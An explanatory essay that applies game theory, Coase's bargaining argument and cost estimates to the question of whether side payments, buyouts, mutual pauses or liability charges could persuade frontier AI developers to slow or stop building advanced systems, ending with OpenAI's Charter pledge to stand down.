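# Could an AI developer be persuaded by a bargain to slow or stop building advanced systems?

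## What a bargain would have to achieve

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many of their employees fear that these systems could become dangerous before anyone has learned to control them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. By September, several chief executives had also publicly supported a slower pace. The petition's signatories make the usual argument that competition is too intense for any company to slow down alone.

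If competition keeps developers from slowing or stopping, a bargain might remove that obstacle. Someone could pay a developer to quit, rivals could agree to hold back together, or a government could offer a company something it wants more than its next model. In return, the developer would agree either to slow or to stop. Slowing means developing at a deliberately limited rate, or only after meeting set safety conditions. Stopping means not building more capable systems at all, for a fixed time or until a stated condition holds. The developer gives up more by stopping, but a stop is probably easier to verify, because checking a slowdown requires an agreed way to measure progress.

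### The parties and what they want

The chief executive may be the wrong person to bargain with, because keeping a promise to slow or stop would depend largely on other people's consent. The board can dismiss the chief executive, investors can refuse further funding, staff can leave and take their knowledge to a competitor, and if the developer belongs to a larger company, the parent has the final say.

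Rival developers and governments also matter. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out that states, firms and researchers are running several overlapping races, each with its own incentives. A pact among American companies could therefore leave the race between the United States and China unchanged.

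The simplest thing to offer is money in return for restraint, which economists call a side payment. Rivals can offer their own restraint, which may be worth more to a developer than cash. Another option is a share in control or benefits, such as a vote in a joint project or a stake in whichever developer continues. Governments can give legal relief, such as permission for competitors to agree on limits that competition law might otherwise forbid. They can also withdraw a threat, such as a pending regulation or, in a bargain between states, sabotage.

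These offers are poor substitutes for each other. An investor who bought shares for the return will usually accept enough cash, but the sum would have to be very large because, by Axios's estimate, roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI. A founder who believes that a rival would handle the technology badly is much harder to pay off, because paying the founder doesn't stop the rival.

### The price of a signature

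A party will sign only if stopping, together with whatever it receives, is worth at least as much to it as carrying on. This is the acceptance condition, and it fixes the lowest offer the party can take:

*lowest acceptable offer = value of continuing − value of stopping*

Both values are the party's own estimates and include anything it cares about, from profit to prestige to staying alive. The value of stopping depends heavily on what rivals do. Suppose a developer expects to be worth $100 billion if it continues. If it stops while its rivals continue, it loses customers and the remaining business is worth $30 billion, so it would need at least $70 billion to agree to stop. If the rivals stop as well, it keeps the market for its current products and is worth perhaps $80 billion, which lowers the price to $20 billion. If its owners also value escaping a dangerous race at $20 billion or more,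 they would agree without payment.

The same calculation can favor continuing even for a party that cares only about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical US government that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds, although it would be even safer if neither country did.

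### The price of a broken promise

Signing is the easier half. Once the others have stopped, a party that secretly carries on may gain a great deal, and it will keep its word only if cheating costs at least as much as it brings in. That is the compliance condition:

*chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from cheating*

If cheating would earn a developer $10 billion and inspectors would catch it half the time, the penalty has to be at least $20 billion to deter it. If they would catch it one time in ten, the penalty has to be at least $100 billion, which may exceed everything the company owns. Penalties other than fines also count, such as lost reputation or a rival's return to full speed. But any penalty has to take effect while it can still harm the developer, and that might no longer be possible once cheating has given the developer an overwhelming lead.

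A bargain depends heavily on verification, the means by which each party checks on the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two competing firms, with a delay between when one gains a capability and when its rival can see it. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. This is a practical concern because AI companies hold unreleased systems that are more capable than the ones they sell.

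### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, shows how the two conditions fit together. Two developers each choose to pause or to race. Each cell gives the developer's payoff first and its rival's second, and higher numbers are better.

In the *prisoner's dilemma* the payoffs are these:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
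| **Developer pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The developer does better to race whether its rival pauses (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. A mutual pause meets the acceptance condition without any side payment, because each side gets 3 instead of 2. But once they have agreed to pause, each can gain 1 by cheating. An expected penalty above 1 removes that incentive and makes the mutual pause stable. If the chance of detection is even, the penalty itself would have to exceed 2.

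Now change the order of the payoffs, so that a lone racer does worse than a developer in a mutual pause. This is the *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt or a trust dilemma:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A developer will pause if it is sure its rival will pause, because a payoff of 4 beats 3, and will race if it expects its rival to race, because 2 beats 1. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on how confident each developer is that the other will pause. Let *q* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. The two are equal at *q* = ½, so pausing is the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause. No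 penalty for cheating is necessary, because a developer that trusts its rival to pause gains nothing by racing.

Promises work differently in the two games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda, distinguishes unconditional commitments from conditional ones. An example of a conditional commitment is a driver in heavy traffic who will make room for another car only if its driver commits to moving on through the lane. In the assurance game, if a developer promises unconditionally to pause and its rival believes the promise, the rival will pause too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same promise gives the rival an opportunity to race and get a payoff of 4.

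A conditional commitment ("we pause if you do") is safer, and if it is binding, it solves even the prisoner's dilemma. A rival that knows its own racing will make the other developer race can choose only between 3 (both pause) and 2 (both race). The commitment has to be binding because, once the rival has paused, the developer that made the promise would gain 1 by breaking it.

### Which game are the developers playing?

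Commentators in the press and in policy debate mostly assume that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Axios used the term for the laboratories' position. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, also classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, but it classes the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say the prisoner's dilemma is central to the case for racing, which they reject. They think advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning, underestimate the dangers of haste, and overlook that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

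Katzke and Futerman argue that states are in a trust dilemma. They start from the premise behind the race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed adversary would therefore be tempted to attack before the superintelligence was finished. It would also be catastrophic if it escaped control, and would give whoever ran it enormous power at home. A government that recognized these dangers would prefer that nobody build it, and would build it only for fear that another state was about to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race 1. Their printed table seems to swap the two mixed outcomes, but their text requires that a lone racer gets 2 and a lone pauser 0. With those payoffs, pausing is the better choice once the rival is about 11% likely to pause. Verification could then be far from perfect, and they think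 little enforcement would be necessary.

That conclusion is only as good as the premise that both governments see the danger, and see it as very large. Abraham and her co-authors at RAND make the dependence explicit. In their model two countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If just one of them accelerates, the slower one still has some chance *x*, below one half, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

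(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before it counts the risk.

If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = ¼, a country gains 2 by accelerating alone. Whether a bargain needs penalties then depends on how large a loss the two governments think the risk carries, even if the technology is the same. If both put the loss at 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and need penalties. If both put it at 4, they are in an assurance game, and each will hold back once it is 50% confident (the gain divided by the loss) that the other will too. If both put it at 8, 25% confidence is enough.

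*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar result with unequal players. When both states fear disaster enough, both pause without a bargain. When neither does, both race, and the incentive to race is strongest when they are level. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. In some cases, however, the leader is frightened enough to pause while the laggard sees its only chance to overtake. Mutual trust would not help then, because the leader would be right not to trust the laggard.

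These are models of states. For companies the closest is Fudenberg and Koh's, in which each firm picks a speed between zero and full while safety research advances at a steady rate of its own. When the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms run a risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. At low risk the firms only ever race, at high risk racing can no longer sustain itself and pacing can, and in the middle either pattern can hold, depending on what each expects of the other. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing to the pair of them when

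effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race together. If racing would raise profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half speed, a risk of disaster equivalent to 5% a year is the break-even point. That is quite a demanding level of fear for a company to act on, though these imaginary firms care about nothing except their own profits.

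Both developers may prefer racing to a mutual pause, which would leave them nothing to trade. Game theorists call this situation Deadlock. It occurs within single rounds of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where two players get 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both are careful. The dilemma appears only when the danger builds up over the whole contest. Two consistently careful players can expect 59 each, while two consistently careless ones can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual care is better for both only if the risk exceeds about 13%. Two executives who put the risk below the equivalent threshold would not sign a mutual pause, even one backed by inspections.

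Which game the developers are playing depends largely on how much danger they believe in, and they need not all believe in the same amount. If one developer has the payoffs of the assurance game and its rival has those of the prisoner's dilemma, the sceptical rival will race whatever happens, which leaves the worried developer no better option than racing too. Trust is enough for a deal among developers who share the fear, but a deal that has to include a sceptic also needs penalties. How large the penalties must be is harder to say. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers in payoff tables beyond their order. The order is enough to determine which game it is, but the size of a penalty depends on the numbers themselves, which nobody knows.

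A party that expects to deal with the same rival for years may keep a bargain even without a formal penalty, because cheating would put future cooperation at risk. The RAND paper shows the limits of this incentive. If everyone knows which round of a prisoner's dilemma is the last, the players cheat in that round, hence in the one before, and so on back to the start. If the end is unknown, patient players can cooperate under the threat of retaliation. But the arrival of AGI would end the game. While AGI seems far off, the returns from years of orderly progress can outweigh the gain from cheating, but those returns shrink as it draws near. A pause that relied on retaliation alone would therefore be weakest when AGI was close, which is also when the pause would matter most.

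### Coase's argument, and where it strains

The idea of paying someone to refrain from harm rests on *The Problem of Social Cost*, an article by the economist Ronald Coase (1960). Coase argues that when one business damages another, the two will find the most valuable arrangement themselves if the legal rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing.

His main example is a farmer next to a cattle-raiser. The farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, earning $2. The cattle trample $3 worth of it, and the law makes their owner pay. The cattle-raiser would pay anything under $3 for the farmer to leave the land empty, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. Any price in between meets the acceptance condition, so they make a deal and cultivation stops. Liability determines who pays whom, but not the size of the herd. If the cattle-raiser owes nothing, the farmer will pay up to $3 for him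 to keep two animals instead of three, and turning that money down costs the cattle-raiser as much as paying damages would have.

Coase also insists that preventing one harm causes another, since protecting a farmer's crops from a neighbor's cattle means less meat. Likewise, a fair price for an AI pause has to account for both the risk it would spare people and whatever medicines and other benefits it would delay.

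He knew that real bargaining is expensive. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check whether the other side is keeping to it, and the cost often prevents a deal. Bargaining over AI faces problems more fundamental than expense.

Coase argued that parties cannot bargain over a harm until they know who is liable for it. There is no settled rule on whether a company is entitled to expose everyone else to some chance of catastrophe or must first get their consent. Such a rule would determine whether the public has to pay developers to stop or developers have to pay the public to continue. Ordinary liability could not fill this gap, because the worst outcomes would leave no court to award damages and perhaps nobody to receive them. Paying developers to stop could also encourage them to build more. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser who expects an offer to reduce his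 herd may enlarge it to raise the offer, and a company could build towards the frontier for the same reason. Even if a developer accepted payment in good faith and stopped, others could take up its work.

The parties also disagree about the size of the harm. The farmer and the cattle-raiser can both count trampled crops, but nobody can count the expected damage from a system that does not exist yet, and estimates differ enormously. People who fear the system can still pay a developer that does not, but the disagreement makes it hard to settle on a price, because a developer that hopes for a large payment has a reason to sound unconcerned.

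The most serious gap is that the people who bear the risk take no part in the bargain. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, approaches this problem through a series of increasingly hard cases. A noisy bakery can settle with its neighbours by giving them free bread, but it cannot settle with a whole city over dirty air, though a city government can step in. When the pollution is global, governments have to agree with each other, and when its effects are also delayed and disputed, politicians have little reason to try. The essay places AI in this last category. Coase himself thought that direct regulation might well do better than bargaining where smoke affects a great many people. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the public has no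 means of bargaining with developers, and any one citizen who paid towards a pause would be buying it for everybody else.

That leaves bargains among the developers, or between them and governments acting for the public. The essay suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down, accepting that they would earn higher profits and everyone else would get less innovation. A reader replied that each member would have a large incentive to defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Even if the cartel held together, it would choose a pace that suited its members. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model weigh only their own lost profits against the chance of disaster, so a speed that satisfies them could still be far too fast for people outside the deal.

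## Paying a developer to stop

The simplest bargain is to buy a frontier developer and close its research, or to pay its staff to do something else. The idea came up years ago in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to spend charitable money where it does the most good. One suggestion was to buy and retire most of the projects aiming at AGI, at least in the West, for perhaps $1 trillion, in the hope that the rest of the world would follow, as countries have largely followed one another on bioethics.

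A cheaper version pays researchers instead of shareholders. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, suggested paying people such as winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, about $5 million each to work on AI safety for a year. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* proposes paying a thousand leading AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on the same problem. Colbourn wanted solutions, and the other proposal is meant to show researchers how hard the problem is, so neither aims at a pause. But a researcher who spends a year on safety isn't building the next model, so the payments would cause some delay even if the safety work failed.

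### What it would cost

The $1 trillion in the original suggestion would no longer buy either OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $1.4 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq that same month, and its issued shares were worth $1.62 trillion at the close on 3 December, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026). A buyer would also have to pay everyone with a right to receive more shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives a first-day value of $1.3 trillion for the issued shares and $1.8 trillion with these further shares included. At the December share price, the larger figure would be about $2.2 trillion.

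Developers also sign contracts for computing power, or compute, years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic has since disclosed purchase commitments and leases of $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some payments running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Switching the machines off would save little. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that about 80% of an earlier $518 billion total was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

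The share price already reflects these bills, on the assumption that the machines will earn more than they cost, so the bills can't simply be added to it. That assumption fails if a buyer stops the research. The buyer will have paid a price based on growth and will be left with contracts for capacity it can't use, unless another company takes them over. The table gives a rough range in trillions of dollars. It assumes a premium based on the 30% or so over the market price that buyers of listed companies often pay.

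| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic (issued shares; all shares) | 1.62 | 2.20 |
| Takeover premium (none; 30%) | 0 | 1.04 |
| Anthropic's contracts (others take all; none) | 0 | 0.90 |
| **Total** | **2.87** | **5.39** |

The high total is between 4% and 5% of the world's annual output, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives as $118 trillion. That total leaves out OpenAI's compute contracts and every other developer. Google and Meta would have to agree to give up research they consider central to their business. Elon Musk's xAI has merged with his rocket company SpaceX.

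The price also changes quickly. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 on 3 December. That is a difference of roughly $650 billion on the issued shares alone. A buyer might do better to wait for a crash, when the companies would be cheaper and any replacement would struggle to raise money, but news of a serious buyer would push the price back up.

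A developer that stops training new models can still sell its old ones, which would recover some of the money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic used less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 to serve customers, and estimates that 66 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that margin, the third quarter's revenue of about $17 billion would yield about $45 billion a year. With no growth, ten years of this income would return about a fifth of the $2.2 trillion, but it probably wouldn't last that long if rivals kept releasing better models. It also wouldn't cover the contracts at first, because $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and serving customers would use only about $10 billion of that.

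### Who could pay

Private donors could not raise nearly enough. Anthropic's listing, the largest in history, and the private share sale alongside it raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That would cover about 2% of the high estimate.

The richest people likely to sympathize with the aim may be Anthropic's own founders. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares would be worth nearly $120 billion, but they are shares in one of the companies to be closed. Even Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, holds only about $2 trillion.

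That leaves large governments. But a government willing to spend trillions to stop the work could also forbid it and pay whatever compensation its courts required, which would probably cost less. Payment makes more sense for developers whose work the government can't forbid, such as those in another country.

### Who would take over

If somebody raised the $5.4 trillion and both companies stopped, their customers would need a new supplier. Observer cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that the two companies receive 86% of what businesses spend on language models through APIs, the connections that let other software use a model. Other developers could compete for that spending and hire thousands of the companies' researchers. They could also attract much of the purchase money, because people who had just sold trillions of dollars' worth of AI shares may well want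 to buy others. This is the replacement problem: when one developer stops, others take up its staff, customers and capital and carry on.

Anthropic began in much this way, although OpenAI never stopped. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they thought it was not on a path to develop AI safely, and they quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to WGCU. Five years later, their company has a higher stock market value than OpenAI. Investors are also backing many other candidates. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) mentions funding rounds of $20 billion for xAI and nearly $12 billion for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

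The argument that nobody would replace a developer that stopped is much weaker now that investors value the pursuit of AGI in the trillions. It was reasonable a few years ago, because the founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had pursued AGI when it was unfashionable and unprofitable, and ordinary companies might have taken decades to reach it without them.

A better reply is that few people know how to train a frontier model, and a buyer could pay them to stay out of the field. At the rate in *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, paying a thousand of them would cost $4 billion a year, which is little compared with the purchase price, though people with valuable shares would surely ask for more. Commenters on the proposal pointed out that the researchers have employment contracts and their employers would fight it. After a buyout the employer would no longer object, but the staff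 could still leave for a competitor. California, where both companies have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce agreements that prevent this. It makes an exception for owners who sell their stake in a business, but only while the buyer carries on a similar business there. A buyer might therefore lose this protection by closing the company entirely, but might keep it by stopping training and continuing to sell existing models.

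Talent may also matter less than it did. According to Mint, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. A new developer using a good coding model would need fewer of the people the buyer had paid to stay away.

Chips would be harder to replace. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so others want the capacity it has reserved. A buyer could keep it from them by taking over the contracts and leaving the machines idle, but the buyer's cost would then include the $900.9 billion. Letting another developer use the chips would recover some of that money, but it would also equip a replacement for the developer that stopped.

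Lenders have already planned for a resale. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), citing Fortune, describes a $63 billion arrangement in which a new company buys Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. A credit analyst thought the specialized Google chips that Broadcom makes would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them. That would hurt the lenders but help a buyer who wanted to keep the chips out of use. The resulting shortage would last only until factories made enough new chips to replace them.

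The buyer may not need a permanent stop. If the next developer is nine months behind, buying the two leaders delays the frontier by about nine months, and possibly longer, because followers learn from leaders. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, and Mint thinks they probably include other laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. Those laboratories would have less to copy if the leaders stopped. At $5.4 trillion, though, a nine-month delay would cost $600 billion a month.

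Paying for a temporary pause would cost less than buying the companies outright, at least if every developer took part. If they all stopped for a year and then resumed from the same position, the owners would receive all their later profits a year late. For investors who expect a return of 10% a year, that delay would cost about a tenth of the value of their holdings, or $345 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, plus the contract payments due during the pause. If some rivals carried on, the two companies would return to a market they had already lost, and the cost of the pause would rise towards the price of buying them.

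### Sellers who wait, and sellers who appear

If a buyer needs every developer to stop, each developer has a reason to sell last. If three equal developers share a market worth $3 trillion, each is worth $1 trillion. The buyer pays one developer $1 trillion to leave. The other two now share the whole market, so the second costs $1.5 trillion. The third then has the whole market and costs $3 trillion. The buyer has spent $5.5 trillion on companies that were together worth $3 trillion, even though each sold for only what it was worth at the time. An owner who expected this would refuse to sell first.

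A single offer that takes effect only if all three developers accept would remove the advantage of waiting. It would also give each of them a veto, which the most stubborn could use to demand most of what the deal is worth to the buyer. The buyer could instead require only most of the developers to accept by a fixed date. That may be good enough if the developer that refuses is far behind, but not if it is the leader. When a government needs many small plots of land for a road and some owners refuse to sell, it uses compulsory purchase. It could do the same with AI developers, although their owners would then be forced to sell rather than making a bargain.

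The offer could also create new sellers, like Coase's cattle-raiser with his enlarged herd. A standing offer to buy any frontier developer would assure investors in new AI companies of a buyer even if the product failed. The buyer could rule out payment to any company founded after the announcement, but investors would know that it might not stick to this rule, since a company founded later would be just as dangerous once it reached the frontier. The cost of entry gives better protection, because a company is worth buying out only if it looks like a real threat, and that takes a great deal of money and compute. The fund would therefore attract few pure opportunists, though it might still help serious founders raise money.

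### Owners who would rather build

Money might not be enough to stop even a single developer. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed to go public, one special share gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors. Somebody who bought every Anthropic share on the Nasdaq still could not order the company to stop. The buyer would need the founders' agreement, and they have little to gain from more money because each planned to sell about $250 million of shares at the listing and keep the rest, most of it to give away.

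Founders also have their own reasons to continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the filing as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On this reading, Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Founders who think this way would expect to lose if they accepted a payment to stop while their rivals continued.

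Colbourn's partial answer is that many people who say money doesn't motivate them have never seriously considered what they could do with it besides spend it on themselves. A mathematician could endow scholarships or found an institute. Similarly, a founder who wants AI mainly to cure diseases might consider an offer of $100 billion for medical research.

There is little evidence that money redirects people of this kind. Colbourn reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took up AI safety after a serious offer from OpenAI, and that Huawei hired four Fields medallists, who continued research close to their previous work. Colbourn could not find an institution willing to run his own scheme, and by March 2023 he thought a global moratorium was more urgent.

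### What happened when people tried to buy

In February 2025 Elon Musk and a group of investors tried to buy control of OpenAI, a frontier developer, by bidding $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly turned the offer down the same day, and the board unanimously rejected it within the week.

The refusal is weaker evidence than it seems, because Musk was not offering to pay OpenAI to stop. He owned a competitor, xAI, and said he wanted to return OpenAI to open-source, safety-focused work. The board had reason to distrust him, since he was suing the company and his lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI remained a charity. The price may also have been low. When OpenAI reorganized eight months later, the nonprofit received a stake that the company valued at about $130 billion. The episode shows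 that a board can refuse an enormous sum from a rival without putting the offer to investors, but it is unknown how the same board would have responded to a higher offer from a neutral buyer.

Another well-known offer failed because buyers contributed too little. In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under the Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid $3.6 billion, roughly half of what the oil would have earned. Contributors would receive certificates that Ecuador would have to repay if it drilled. By August 2013 the fund had taken in about $13 million, less than 0.4% of the target, and Correa withdrew the offer. Drilling began in 2016.

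The Yasuní plan had several advantages over an AI buyout. The price was modest, the oil could not move elsewhere, and satellites could detect a drilling rig. It failed largely because every country would benefit whether or not it paid, and other countries were already benefiting for free while Ecuador held back. A fund to stop AI developers would face the same problem at a price a thousand times higher. In a 2023 referendum, about 59% of Ecuador's voters chose to end the drilling without the payment that foreign governments had declined to make. The shutdown has been slow.

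In *Buy Coal!* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad considers what a coalition of countries should buy to limit climate change when other countries don't care about it. If the coalition burns less fuel, the world price falls and the others burn more. It could instead dig up less, but that would raise the price and lead the others to dig up more. Harstad proposes that the coalition buy foreign deposits and leave them in the ground, starting with those that are barely worth mining.

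Suppose coal sells for $50 a ton. A foreign mine with costs of $10 a ton earns $40 on each ton and would be expensive to buy. One with costs of $49 earns $1, and one with costs of $53 is not worth opening. The last two would be cheap to buy, and they are the mines that would expand or open if the coalition cut its own output and the price rose to $55. Once the coalition owns them, it can cut its output without other producers replacing the lost coal.

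By this reasoning, buying OpenAI and Anthropic would be a mistake. Like the $10 mines, they are the most expensive to buy, and closing them would do the most to bring in new producers. A government following Harstad would restrain its own leading developers by law and spend its money on the foreign companies that would otherwise expand to replace them. DeepSeek's reported $12 billion funding round suggests how much cheaper companies behind the leaders can be, although that is the size of one investment, not the price of the company. China also might not allow a sale at any price.

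Buying out an AI company has a less lasting effect than buying a coal deposit, because researchers who sell one company can start another, and today's marginal developer may be next year's leader. The closest equivalents to a coal deposit in AI are chips and the factories that make them. They are more promising to buy up than companies because they are physical, scarce and slow to replace, though bulk purchases would also encourage manufacturers to build more.

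### Making developers pay instead

In all these schemes, the public or someone acting for it pays developers to stop. Under an opposite proposal, called apocalypse insurance, developers pay the public for the danger they create. Ordinary liability insurance against the end of humanity would cost almost nothing, since nobody would be left to make a claim. A developer would therefore pay in advance, to everyone it puts at risk, and would pay more if it behaved more recklessly.

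Even small risks would be very expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, or about 1% a year. With eight billion people and a value of $1 million per life, well below what regulators in rich countries use, a 1% risk costs $80 trillion a year, about two-thirds of the world's output. If Anthropic spent all its revenue on the premium, its latest quarterly revenue, annualized, would cover a yearly risk of about 1 in 120,000.

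This arrangement avoids many of the problems with a buyout. Any replacement developer would owe the premium too, nobody could profit by founding a dangerous company to be paid to close it, and nobody would have to raise money for a fund. But no developer would volunteer to pay the premium, so a government would have to impose it, and development could then move to countries without one. Someone would also have to set the probability on which the premium is based. Hubinger's estimate would make the premium amount to a ban, while a skeptic's might make it a minor business expense. The idea's proponent did not expect any country to adopt it, and favored a worldwide shutdown enforced by states.

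A credible chance of such a charge could still make a buyout cheaper by lowering the value of continuing. If OpenAI's owners expected to keep $1.25 trillion by continuing and nothing by stopping, they would want at least $1.25 trillion to stop. If they expected future charges to take $1 trillion of that, $250 billion would be enough.

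## OpenAI's promise to stand down, and who can bind a company

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published a short statement of principles called the Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It asked for nothing in return. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

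A promise like this can meet the acceptance condition without a side payment if the party making it cares only about the outcome. OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. An investor in OpenAI would view the promise differently, because the shares would lose much of their value if OpenAI began assisting another company instead of competing with it.

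The promise also does not require a pause in development, and OpenAI's staff and chips could help the leading project reach AGI sooner. The hope is that a leader with one fewer competitor would spend the extra time on safety, but the Charter does not require the leader to promise that in return.

### What the words leave open

Nearly every condition in the clause requires a judgment that OpenAI would make itself. It could decide that a rival's values were wrong or that its precautions were inadequate. OpenAI called the two-year trigger only "typical" and wrote that it "might be" the condition. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and there is no agreed way to measure that. OpenAI would also have to estimate the rival's odds of success without seeing its best systems. The rival could show them to OpenAI, but it would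 risk revealing them to a competitor that then decided to keep competing.

The words "before we do" give OpenAI another way to avoid standing down. The leading developers use similar methods and chips, so evidence that one of them is two years from AGI suggests that the others are close too. Suppose OpenAI gives Anthropic a 60% chance of success within two years and itself 55%. Both would have passed the typical threshold, so OpenAI could reasonably deny that either company was getting there first. OpenAI could also cite the Charter as a reason to continue, since it wrote there that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective.

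The clause would be stronger if it named an outside panel to judge the odds and specified which work must stop once they pass 50%. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, once had a similar term, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved AGI. A 2025 revision required an independent panel to confirm the achievement. Willison (2026) traced the term's wording back to 2019 and found that it appeared to end in April 2026. So even a term with a contract and a great deal of money behind it lasted only as long as both parties wanted it. The stop-and-assist promise has no counterparty, so OpenAI could drop it without anyone else's agreement.

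### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise. The Charter remains on its website with the clause intact, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the signed agreement that set the terms of this change, requires the new company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. However, a duty to publish the promise is weaker than a duty to keep it. Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the agreement, so a rival that wanted OpenAI to stand down would have difficulty enforcing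 the agreement.

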